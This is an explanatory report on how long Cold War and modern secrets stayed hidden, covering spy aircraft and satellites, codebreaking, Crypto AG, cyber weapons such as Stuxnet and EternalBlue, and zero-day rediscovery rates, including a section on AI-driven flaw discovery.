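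Officials were by then discussing whether to reveal some version of the aircraft. The Air Force was buying its own variants and could not explain the rising cost, and some journalists had already heard about the plane. Another problem was that secret contracts had given Lockheed a $700 million head start over other manufacturers on the technology for a supersonic airliner, which Congress was debating. By 1962 the United States also knew that a new Soviet radar, linked to a computer, could track such fast aircraft. In November 1963 the CIA's director still argued that an announcement could wait, but by February 1964 he had given up hope of sending the A-12 over the Soviet Union and agreed that it was time to make one.

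On February 29, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson announced an experimental jet called the "A-11" without mentioning the CIA. The speed and altitude he gave were real, but Lockheed's chief designer had chosen the name because it belonged to an earlier design without the A-12's protection against radar. The Air Force's photographs showed a different aircraft, the YF-12A interceptor, as Aviation Week explained 60 years later. Two of the interceptors had to be rushed to a base in California to support the story.

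The next day the New York Herald Tribune's *2,000 MPH JET* (1964) called the plane "a secret since 1959". The date was about right, but the A-12 was still secret. The Air Force's versions now gave it better cover, since anyone who glimpsed an A-12 could assume it belonged to the acknowledged program. When an A-12 crashed in January 1967, killing its pilot, the Air Force reported a missing SR-71, another variant that Johnson had made public in 1964.

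The A-12 flew its first operational mission, over North Vietnam, on May 31, 1967. Its equipment detected no radar signals, so the flight had apparently gone unnoticed. That October, North Vietnamese crews fired at least six missiles at an A-12, which the United States had still not acknowledged, and a fragment lodged in its wing. The government retired the A-12 in 1968 after only 29 operational missions, mainly because it could not justify paying for two similar fleets.

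More information about the A-12 came out gradually. The CIA published an unclassified official history in 2007, along with about 1,500 pages of records, according to its *A-12 OXCART Reconnaissance Aircraft Documentation*. A partial and misleading acknowledgement came four and a half years after the design was chosen, and the full official account came 48 years after.

### CORONA and the Discoverer cover story

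CORONA was the first American program to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. Eisenhower approved it in February 1958. The press had already written about an Air Force satellite project, so officials publicly canceled the part that would return film to Earth and restarted it in secret with the CIA.

Nobody could hide the rockets taking off from the California coast, so the Air Force called the satellites Discoverer and said they were for engineering tests and scientific research. This cover story also explained why the satellites dropped capsules by parachute, which aircraft tried to catch over the Pacific. After 18 months of failures, the Air Force recovered the first film in August 1960. The film from that one capsule covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. In 1962, the government dropped the Discoverer name and stopped explaining what such launches were for.

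Secrecy may also have helped CORONA get started. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that managers in open agencies tend to reject risky ideas at the outset because they would share the blame for a failure. In a secretive agency, researchers can test an idea first and ask for approval once they have evidence that it works. CORONA is one of the paper's two main cases, and Joseph and Poznansky believe the program might have been shelved without secrecy inside the government. The other is MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to develop mind control, which suggests that the same freedom also protects bad ideas.

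The Soviet Union knew early that American satellites were taking photographs. In 1962 it asked the United Nations to outlaw spying from space, but by then it was launching its own photographic satellites, and it dropped the demand the following year. In the arms control agreements of 1972, both countries promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification". The phrase covered spy satellites, which neither government had officially acknowledged. As with the U-2, the two governments shared a secret that they kept from the public.

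The American public had plenty of hints about spy satellites before the government acknowledged them. In 1967, President Johnson told an audience in Nashville that the knowledge gained from space photography was worth ten times the cost of the space program, and newspapers printed the remark. The government officially acknowledged photoreconnaissance satellites on October 1, 1978, when President Jimmy Carter mentioned them in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. He wanted to reassure Americans that the country could verify a new arms treaty.

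Carter acknowledged satellite reconnaissance 20 years after CORONA's approval but gave no details of any particular system. President Bill Clinton declassified CORONA's photographs in February 1995, 37 years after the program began and almost 23 years after it ended.

### The agency that ran the satellites

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), founded in September 1961 to manage spy satellites, was officially secret for 31 years, until the government acknowledged it in September 1992. But the *New York Times* had named it in January 1971, and a Senate committee accidentally included it in a published report in 1973. The NRO's existence was therefore hidden from the public for a little over nine years, and officials declined to confirm it for two decades after it had appeared in print.

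### What a rival can learn from an orbit

A country with radar or good telescopes can track a satellite and calculate days in advance when it will pass overhead, unless the satellite changes its orbit. At a height of 250 kilometers, a satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. The Earth turns roughly 22 degrees in that time, so each pass crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometers west of the one before. India used such predictions to hide its preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests.

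The orbit also hints at the satellite's purpose. A camera works best from a low orbit that passes near the poles, since this eventually takes it over almost every country. A satellite that intercepts radio signals may instead follow a long ellipse that keeps it high above the northern hemisphere for hours at a time.

A rival can measure a spy satellite's height but not the width of its mirror, so the orbit does not reveal how good the camera is. The smallest detail a perfect camera can make out on the ground is about 1.22 times the wavelength of light, multiplied by the satellite's height and divided by the width of its mirror or lens. From 250 kilometers, in green light, a half-meter mirror could distinguish details of about 30 centimeters, and a 2.4-meter mirror could distinguish details of about 6 centimeters.

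The cameras on GAMBIT, an American satellite built for close-up photographs, improved in ways that its orbit alone would not have revealed. According to the National Security Archive, the first camera's resolution improved from about four feet in 1963 to about two feet in 1966, and the next camera commonly reached six inches. A rival also cannot tell from the orbit which sites a satellite photographed, or whether its camera still works.

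Released pictures can fill in some of these gaps. In August 2019 President Donald Trump posted a sharp photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site. Amateur trackers used the shadows and the viewing angle to work out when and from where it was taken, and matched it to an American satellite whose orbit they already knew. The photograph also revealed how much detail the satellite could capture.

### The KH-11 manual

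The KH-11, first launched on December 19, 1976, sent its pictures to the ground by radio instead of dropping film in capsules, so American analysts could see them almost immediately. Using radio also made the satellite's purpose harder to guess. By most accounts, Soviet analysts knew its orbit but did not at first realize that it took photographs, so their forces did not hide equipment when it passed over.

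William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee, took a copy of the KH-11 spy satellite's technical manual when he left the agency in late 1977, and a few months later sold it to a Soviet intelligence officer in Athens for $3,000. The CIA did not notice that the manual was missing until Kampiles told a former colleague about his dealings with the Soviets. Investigators then found that more than a dozen other copies were unaccounted for.

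The most important facts about the KH-11 stayed secret from Moscow for little more than a year after launch. The public learned its name within two years, at Kampiles's trial in November 1978, because the government could not prosecute him without discussing what he had sold. He was sentenced to 40 years and served 18.

The older GAMBIT satellite first flew in July 1963, and a third photographic satellite, HEXAGON, followed in June 1971. The NRO declassified both in September 2011. HEXAGON, which photographed huge areas on film, was so large that the press nicknamed it "Big Bird" in the 1970s. The government released most pictures from GAMBIT's first camera in 2002, nine years before it declassified the program, but held back those of Israel.

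The Soviet Union may also have learned a good deal about the older GAMBIT and HEXAGON satellites, from sources that have never been made public, so these official dates do not show that the United States protected them better than the KH-11.

### JUMPSEAT and the wait for declassification

The most recent of these declassifications was of JUMPSEAT, a family of satellites in high elliptical orbits that intercepted radio signals. The Space Review's *High Jump* describes the first launch, on the night of March 21, 1971. The darkness hid the rocket's unusual shape from distant onlookers, but anyone at the base could tell it was new. The last satellites stayed in service until 2006.

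According to The Aviationist's *NRO Officially Declassifies JUMPSEAT First Gen Signals Intelligence Satellites* (2026), the NRO's director signed the memo declassifying JUMPSEAT on December 4, 2025, and the agency announced it on January 28, 2026. The first JUMPSEAT satellite had launched almost 55 years earlier. Leaks and press reports had already made the program's existence public, according to Clark (2026) in *US spy satellite agency declassifies high-flying Cold War listening post*. The declassification added pictures of the satellites and the agency's own account of the program's purpose and development.

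The table also includes GRAB, a Navy satellite that recorded Soviet radar signals. Its cover was unusually good because it also carried a real experiment to measure solar radiation.

| Satellite | First successful mission | End of service | Declassified | Years from first mission | Years from end of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB | June 1960 | 1962 | 1998 | 38 | 36 |
| CORONA | August 1960 | 1972 | 1995 | 34 | 23 |
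| GAMBIT | July 1963 | 1984 | 2011 | 48 | 27 |
| JUMPSEAT | March 1971 | 2006 | 2026 | 55 | 20 |
| HEXAGON | June 1971 | 1984 | 2011 | 40 | 27 |

In all five cases, the government waited at least 20 years after the satellites stopped working before declassifying them. JUMPSEAT stayed secret the longest, mainly because it was in use for 35 years.

The table omits the KH-11 because it is a censored case, meaning its secrecy has not fully ended. The United States still flies improved versions and keeps most of the design classified, half a century after the first launch and more than 48 years after Kampiles sold the manual.

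## How long did secrets in codebreaking and cyber weapons last?

Codebreaking programs have often stayed secret longer than aircraft programs. The four in the table below were hidden from the public for 16 to 50 years. Two cyber weapons, programs built to attack other people's computers, stayed secret for less time, one for about three years and the other for more than five.

Codebreaking methods and cyber weapons resemble AI capabilities more closely than a stealth fighter does. A fighter has to fly, where outsiders may see it, and a rival who learns its shape still needs factories to build one. Codebreaking methods and cyber weapons consist of knowledge and code, so a few people in an ordinary office can develop them. The holder can often use them for years without the victim noticing, and outsiders can reinvent them without seeing the original work. An AI capability shares most of these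 features once the system is trained, although the training takes far more hardware.

| Secret | Start | First outsider known to learn or reinvent it | Public exposure | Years hidden from the public | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Enigma | December 1932 | Soviet Union, by 1943 | 1974 | About 42 | 3 Polish mathematicians at first; nearly 10,000 staff at Bletchley Park by 1945 |
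| GCHQ's public-key cryptography | January 1970 | American academics, 1976 | December 1997 | 28 | 3 inventors, plus colleagues and allied agencies |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | Israeli academics, about 1988 | August 1990 | 16 | 10 named IBM developers; NSA number unknown |
| CIA ownership of Crypto AG | June 1970 | Swiss intelligence, by 1993 | February 2020 | 50 | About 250 employees in the 1970s, few of whom knew |
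| Stuxnet | In use by November 2007 | Belarusian security firm, June 2010 | Mid-2010 | Almost 3 | Unknown |
| EternalBlue | In use by about 2012 | Thieves, by early 2017 | April 2017 | More than 5 | Unknown |

### Enigma

The German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out its wiring in December 1932, and he and two colleagues were soon reading German messages. Poland shared the method with Britain and France in July 1939. Britain expanded the work at Bletchley Park. By early 1945 nearly 10,000 people worked there, most of whom saw only one step of the process.

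The Germans could not detect that a message had been read, but an attack based on it could make them suspicious. British commanders therefore often sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy that codebreakers had located before attacking it, so that the crews would blame the plane. German investigators reviewed Enigma's security several times and never accepted that the Allies were reading its traffic routinely. The German navy still added a fourth rotor to its U-boat machines in February 1942, and Bletchley Park could not read most of that traffic for about ten months, even though its earlier success remained secret.

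The Soviet Union learned during the war that Britain was reading German messages. John Cairncross, the spy who had reported on uranium in 1941, later worked at Bletchley Park and passed decrypted messages to his Soviet handlers. Britain had good reason to stay silent after 1945, because other governments went on using cipher machines like Germany's. Books in Polish and French described the early codebreaking in 1967 and 1973, but most people learned of it three decades after the war from *The Ultra Secret*, which the former intelligence officer Frederick Winterbotham published in 1974.

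### Public-key cryptography: one idea, invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. Armies had to deliver huge numbers of keys safely, a task that *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* calls a headache. James Ellis, who wrote it, worked for the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. He had read a wartime American report about a telephone system in which the receiver added noise to the line and then subtracted it, so that an eavesdropper heard only the noise. He realized that two people could communicate securely without sharing a key if the receiver took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he proved this in a classified paper, but he had no practical method.

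Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, supplied one in November 1973. The receiver chooses two prime numbers and reveals only their product, N. The sender raises the message, written as a number, to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone can do this, but reversing it requires knowing the two primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them from a large N.

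With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35. To encrypt the message 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power and divides by 35, which leaves a remainder of 18. The receiver raises 18 to the fifth power and divides by 7, then raises 18 to the third power and divides by 5. Both divisions leave a remainder of 2, and the only number below 35 that leaves those remainders is 2, the original message. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

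Academics reached the same ideas on their own. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general concept in June 1976 and, that November, a working way to agree on keys. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA algorithm, which is nearly identical to Cocks's method. GCHQ and its allies therefore had the concept to themselves for about six and a half years, and Cocks's method for less than three and a half.

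The agencies noticed the rediscovery at once. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* quotes a memo of October 15, 1976 from the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, which concluded that the technique was "a 'SECRET' no longer." GCHQ no longer had exclusive possession of the technique, but it hid for another 21 years that it had discovered it first.

Whitfield Diffie heard hints that intelligence agencies had already discovered public-key cryptography. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, claimed in a speech that his agency had discovered it in the early 1970s. In 1982 Diffie tracked down James Ellis of GCHQ and took him to a pub in Cheltenham. Ellis denied being a cryptographer. When Diffie suddenly asked how he had come to invent the method, Ellis replied, "that is what you did." GCHQ published its papers on the method on December 16, 1997, three weeks after Ellis died.

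Some historians were dissatisfied with the disclosure. Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that GCHQ released only electronic versions of the papers, which outsiders could not check against the originals. The NSA memo makes GCHQ's claim more convincing, because it cited a 1974 GCHQ paper more than 20 years before anyone could gain a public reputation from it. Diffie also accepted that Ellis had thought of the idea independently.

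GCHQ gained little from its head start. Cocks recalls in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency studied how to use his method and decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. Campbell blames secrecy as well. Malcolm Williamson, who invented GCHQ's version of the Diffie–Hellman method, wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. Unlike an academic, he could ask only people with clearances. Even a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties first read about the technique in *Scientific American*. By 1986 the United States was using RSA in monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site.

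### Differential cryptanalysis: a secret behind a public standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data, such as bank transactions. A team at IBM had designed it around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA. The government published the whole algorithm, but IBM withheld the reasons for some design choices. Those choices protected DES against an attack that no outsider had yet described.

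The attack, differential cryptanalysis, uses pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES combines the message with the key using an operation called XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If an attacker encrypts messages *a* and *b* under the same unknown key *k*, the key drops out of the difference between them:

(*a* XOR *k*) XOR (*b* XOR *k*) = *a* XOR *b*

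The attacker can therefore follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key. Some differences are more common than others after each round of scrambling, and with enough pairs these patterns reveal parts of the key.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, names ten developers, himself included, and explains that IBM kept quiet about the technique after discussions with the NSA, because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American lead in cryptography. Since the design was unexplained, many people suspected that it hid a deliberate weakness, when it actually made the cipher stronger. Outsiders recovered several of the design rules by studying the published cipher.

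The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. He revealed the technique at a conference in August 1990. In *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"*, Gilmore (1990) called it the "biggest news" there. The attack could break eight-round DES in two minutes on a personal computer. Against the full 16 rounds it needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, which made it impractical and suggested that IBM had prepared well.

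IBM's team did not admit that it already knew about differential cryptanalysis until others had published it. Biham and Shamir (1993) report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the team stayed silent for 18 years. They asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, and he refused to answer. The team may therefore have kept a stronger attack secret for longer. Other discoveries about cryptography in current use were still unpublished in December 2026.

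### Crypto AG: the hidden owner

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, each owned half of it from June 12, 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from June 30, 1994. The agencies had the company weaken the machines so that they could read customers' messages. In a history of the operation, quoted in a Daily Herald reprint, the CIA boasted that foreign governments were "paying good money" for the privilege of having their messages read.

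Rivals could not reinvent this secret, because it was a fact about who owned a company. They could still discover that the machines were weak, and some customers became suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, who apparently knew nothing about the owners, and held him for nine months. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, Schneier (2020) remarks that the affair was not new and links to a 1995 press story about the rigging of the machines. The rigging therefore reached the newspapers after 25 years, and the ownership after 50.

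A parliamentary inquiry, summarized in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 who owned the company. It used that knowledge to decrypt foreign messages but did not tell the responsible minister. According to a Swiss government document, the defense minister was first briefed in August 2019, when journalists were already working on the story.

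The secret ended when internal CIA and BND papers leaked to reporters from Germany, Switzerland and the United States, who investigated for more than two years and published in February 2020. *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020) was one of their reports. The operation had survived decades of public suspicion, partly because many customers kept buying the machines. The Soviet Union and China were never customers, so the CIA had little chance to fool its most capable rivals.

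### Stuxnet and EternalBlue

A codebreaker can work on intercepted messages without touching the target's equipment, but a cyber weapon usually has to run on the target's computers, so using it can give the target a copy.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The oldest version researchers have found was in circulation by November 2007. Later versions spread beyond Natanz, and in June 2010 a Belarusian security firm found one while investigating a customer's computers in Iran. Within months, researchers had analyzed the code and identified its target. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built the worm. Neither government has officially acknowledged this.

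Stuxnet relied on four unpatched flaws in Microsoft software. A hacking magazine had described one of them in April 2009, more than a year before Microsoft fixed it, and apparently few people noticed. Publishing a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's maintainers act on it.

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows to take over computers remotely. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years. After learning of a theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool that April. In May the WannaCry worm used it to lock hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. In June another attack, NotPetya, caused billions of dollars in damage. Both used EternalBlue to spread through computers that did not have the fix.

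The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group began using some of the NSA's other hacking tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers first appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools from attacks it had observed, rather than stolen them.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Software flaws are numerous enough to study statistically, unlike the historical cases. A zero-day is a flaw with no publicly released fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Two studies from 2017 gave different estimates of how often someone finds a flaw that another party already knows about.

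*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group that develops exploits, some of whose researchers had worked for governments. The group withheld another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown in March 2016. Ablon and Bogart treated these as censored cases, using statistical methods that count how long each flaw had stayed unknown so far without assuming that it became known when the study ended.

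RAND's 2017 study "Zero Days, Thousands of Nights" found that software flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. Nothing about a flaw, such as its type or the system it affected, reliably predicted how long it would stay secret. Exploits bought from outside sellers lasted 1.4 years on average, possibly because more people already knew about them.

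Outsiders found and disclosed under 1 percent of the group's stockpile within 90 days, about 5.7 percent in a typical year, and 40 percent over the whole 14 years.

The yearly figure and the average life are hard to reconcile. At a constant exposure rate of 5.7 percent a year, half of the flaws would still be secret after about 12 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of about 14.5 percent, at which half would be exposed in less than five years. This may be partly because the 5.7 percent is a median across one-year periods, so a few periods with many discoveries barely affect it. The average life is probably the safer guide to how long a particular flaw will last, because Ablon and Bogart estimated it directly from survival times.

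*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) searched public bug reports for flaws that at least two separate parties had reported before the fix came out.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 exploits held by one private group | 2,679 reported flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity |
| Software | Mostly closed-source, especially Microsoft's | Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
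| What counted as rediscovery | An outsider made the flaw public | A second party reported the same flaw |
| Result | 5.7 percent in a year | 12.7 percent overall, from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for Android |

More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues had to correct an earlier version of the paper because Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome. Herr and Schneier acknowledged two mistakes shortly after publication, in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), and the revision lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

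Differences between the samples explain much of the remaining gap. People who report bugs to Google often use similar tools on the same popular program, so they tend to find the same flaws. A group that sells exploits to governments has reason to look for flaws that others will miss. Reports to vendors also include flaws that are easy to find but hard to exploit. However, Herr and colleagues probably missed some duplicates, because they could count them only until the fix came out and some vendors didn't record them. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credited only one.

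Neither study measured how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps quiet, which is what a government most wants to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that public disclosure is an imperfect substitute for that measurement. Some people in the trade also thought the 6.9-year figure was too high. An exploit seller named Brown said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. His stock may have been unusual, but he was also describing a more recent market, in which many more people were looking for flaws.

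### Has AI sped up rediscovery?

Both studies describe a period when people did most of the searching for flaws, with help from simpler automatic tools. By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any previous full year.

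If the chance that someone rediscovers a hidden flaw rises in proportion to the number of flaws people find, this doubling would raise that chance from 5.7 to about 11.4 percent a year. Half of a stockpile would then be rediscovered in about six years instead of 12. The average life of a flaw, which Ablon and Bogart put at 6.9 years, would fall to about three and a half.

The true change could be smaller. Some of the new reports concern recent code, or obscure programs that nobody had examined, and finding those flaws doesn't expose an old flaw in Windows. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so most of the additional flaws may not be the kind an intelligence agency would keep.

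The change could also be larger for the most valuable flaws. Herr and colleagues argued that when a search tool is widely available, different people are more likely to find the same flaw with it. Thousands of people now use the same few AI models to search the same popular programs, and a model that finds a flaw for one person may well find it for another. The private group behind the 2017 data relied on rare skills, and AI models that anyone can rent weaken that advantage.

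A flaw may remain useful for a while after someone else discovers it, because repairs are falling behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. An agency could still use such a flaw for months after it stops being the only one to know about it.

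Counts of new flaws measure rediscovery only indirectly. A better test would be to run a current AI model on the old software versions containing the flaws that the private group held and that were still secret in 2016, and count how many of those flaws it finds.

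## Why did governments reveal secret programs, and how did money force the decision?

Some governments have revealed a secret weapon because they wanted a rival to know about it, and others because the program had grown too large to hide. As spending on a program grows, more people must know about it. A new bomber needs factories, thousands of workers and billions of dollars, while a codebreaking method may need only a few mathematicians. In the United States, the growing number of people who knew about stealth technology helped force the government to reveal it in 1980, and pressure from Congress later led the government to disclose part of the cost of the B-2 bomber. Britain, however, kept a £1 billion warhead program from Parliament until the work was nearly finished.

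### To conceal or to reveal

A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy used practice depth charges and hand grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain said he would prepare the torpedo for launch, and a senior officer talked him out of it. In a 2021 paper for CSDS, a deterrence research center at the US Air Force's Air University, Major John LaMonica argues that Soviet secrecy had made the torpedo useless as a deterrent. He draws the same lesson from Israel's unacknowledged nuclear weapons, which did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking in 1973. That example is weaker because newspapers had been writing about Israel's Dimona reactor since 1960, so the attackers may have suspected that Israel had a bomb but doubted that it would use one.

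Revealing a weapon can also ruin it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call a capability "clandestine" if it may stop working once the enemy learns of it. In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability.

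Most earlier scholars concluded that governments have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that this is too simple for a long peacetime rivalry, in which looking strong can be worth losing some surprise. They theorize that a government is more likely to reveal a capability if it has, or could develop, another way to do the same job, and if the rival seems unlikely to counter the revealed capability effectively.

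According to East German intelligence, the United States had a program in the 1980s called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington had a strong reason to hide the program. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defense conversations to prove that Moscow was lying. This disclosure was less risky because the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

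In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long test their theory mainly on the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, which they say confirms their predictions. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that American leaders had to keep reconsidering what to show because early Soviet submarines had short-range missiles and had to approach the American coast, while later ones could fire from protected waters near home. But one well-studied case gives limited support to a general theory. It is also hard to measure in advance how replaceable a capability is or how quickly a rival will respond, and officials who have decided to reveal a capability have an incentive to call it replaceable.

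Governments can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe an alleged American campaign in the 1980s to convince Moscow that stealth was real while feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. This doesn't show that the campaign worked, because the Soviets might have failed to build one even without the deception.

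A revealed weapon can be useful even before combat. Mahnken (2020) notes in *Selective Disclosure* that the Soviet Union spent about 15 percent of its military budget on air defense, so the prospect of a new American bomber could push it to spend more on radars and missiles and less on offensive weapons. Secrecy also makes it harder to prepare to use a weapon. Holmes points out that crews who can't practice with a hidden weapon may use it badly. Green and Long quote a war-game designer who said secret weapons appeared in the games as "magic pixie dust", because most players were told only to trust that the weapons would work.

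The people involved in a secret program often disagree about whether to reveal it. According to Mahnken, program managers want publicity to protect their funding, security officers want secrecy, and commanders want both surprise and realistic training. Only a defense secretary or the civilian head of a military service has the authority to settle the disagreement. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, had to do so in August 1980.

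### The stealth announcement of August 1980

The Pentagon classified the existence of its stealth program in 1977. In June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, wrote a fairly detailed article about it from unclassified sources, but he agreed not to print it. By 1980 the program's annual funding was perhaps 100 times its initial level. The *Journal* put it at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and reported that only a few dozen government officials had known the details.

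The House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981) gives the sequence of events.

| Date in 1980 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 28 | The *Washington Post* describes a secret bomber "invisible to enemy radar". The Pentagon decides to ignore the story |
| August 14 | The *Post* prints a more serious leak, in the same week as an item in *Aviation Week* |
| August 18 | William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, offers Schemmer new information and urges him to publish it by August 21 |
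| August 20 | Perry briefs the House Armed Services Committee and stresses absolute secrecy. That evening ABC television shows drawings of the aircraft |
| August 22 | Brown and Perry announce stealth technology at a press conference |
| August 26 | The Pentagon first asks for an investigation of the leaks |
| August 27 | A House subcommittee opens hearings |

Brown told reporters that the leaks had made it neither appropriate nor credible to deny that the program existed. He blamed the leaks on the growing number of people who knew about it, according to the transcript in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980). The program had grown, and a debate in Congress about new bombers meant that more legislators and their staff needed to know about it. Brown also wanted to correct a claim that Carter had canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977 because a stealth bomber was on the way. He said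 the stealth bomber had not reached the design stage by then.

Perry said the government would keep secret the techniques, how well each one worked, and the characteristics, funding and schedules of particular aircraft. Brown would not say whether Lockheed was involved. When a reporter objected that stories about an invisible bomber had already appeared in March 1979, based on a government arms control document, Brown asked why the reporters were all there.

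Brown later told the subcommittee that he had considered three responses. He could refuse to comment, but reporters would have taken that as confirmation and competed to find out more. He could discredit the story, but that would have meant deceiving the public, which he rejected as wrong and unworkable. He chose the third, which was to admit what the Soviets could already read and set strict new limits, which he called a "firebreak", on everything else. Perry testified that he had already warned Brown after the June leak that they could not hide the program's existence much longer.

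General Richard Ellis, who commanded the American bomber force, had urged the Air Force to discredit the *Post*'s story. He argued that years of warning would let the Soviets prepare countermeasures before a stealth bomber entered service.

### Was it an election stunt?

Carter was running for reelection against Ronald Reagan, who accused him of neglecting defense and cited the cancellation of the B-1. A stealth bomber was a good answer to that charge, and Brown called the technology a major advance ten weeks before the vote. He denied that the announcement had anything to do with the election. *The Invisible Airplane Issue*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported widespread concern that the real aim was to stop Congress from ordering a new bomber based on conventional technology.

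Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral who had headed the Navy, made the most serious accusation. He testified that unnamed sources in the Pentagon and the White House had told him Carter personally decided to leak some information to give the administration an excuse to announce the rest. Zumwalt's sources said David Aaron, a deputy national security adviser, had given the information to the *Post*. Aaron denied it in an affidavit, and a dispute over executive privilege kept the subcommittee from questioning him in person. Carter also denied that he or his staff had leaked anything. He ordered the FBI to find the source, according to NZPA's *F.B.I. probe of leak*.

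In February 1981, after Carter lost the election, the subcommittee concluded that the administration had held the press conference to make itself look good, and that doing so had seriously damaged national security. The subcommittee could not determine whether the administration had arranged the leaks. Its chairman, Samuel Stratton, was a Democrat like Carter, so party loyalty doesn't explain the criticism.

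The best evidence of a political motive is that Perry approached Schemmer to get new details into a magazine quickly. Schemmer told him that releasing them was irresponsible, and an official trying to limit the damage from leaks would not obviously want to rush them out. But Perry's other explanation is also convincing. The program's funding had grown a hundredfold, so it needed far more people and would probably have leaked within a year or two regardless of the election.

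The damage seems to have been smaller than the subcommittee feared. The F-117 remained officially secret for another eight years, the public did not see the B-2 until 1988, and the Soviets had no known countermeasure by then. Brown's effort to limit further disclosure largely worked, even if the election influenced its timing.

### How secret spending shows

A government can hide spending by giving a program a meaningless code name, leaving out the amount, or putting the money under a dull heading, as Congress did for the atomic bomb in 1944. Outsiders can sometimes find the missing amount by subtraction. If a published budget gives $10 billion as the total for aircraft, but the aircraft it lists cost only $7.5 billion, the other $2.5 billion went to something the government did not want to name. If the gap was $500 million three years earlier, at least one secret program has probably moved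 from research into production.

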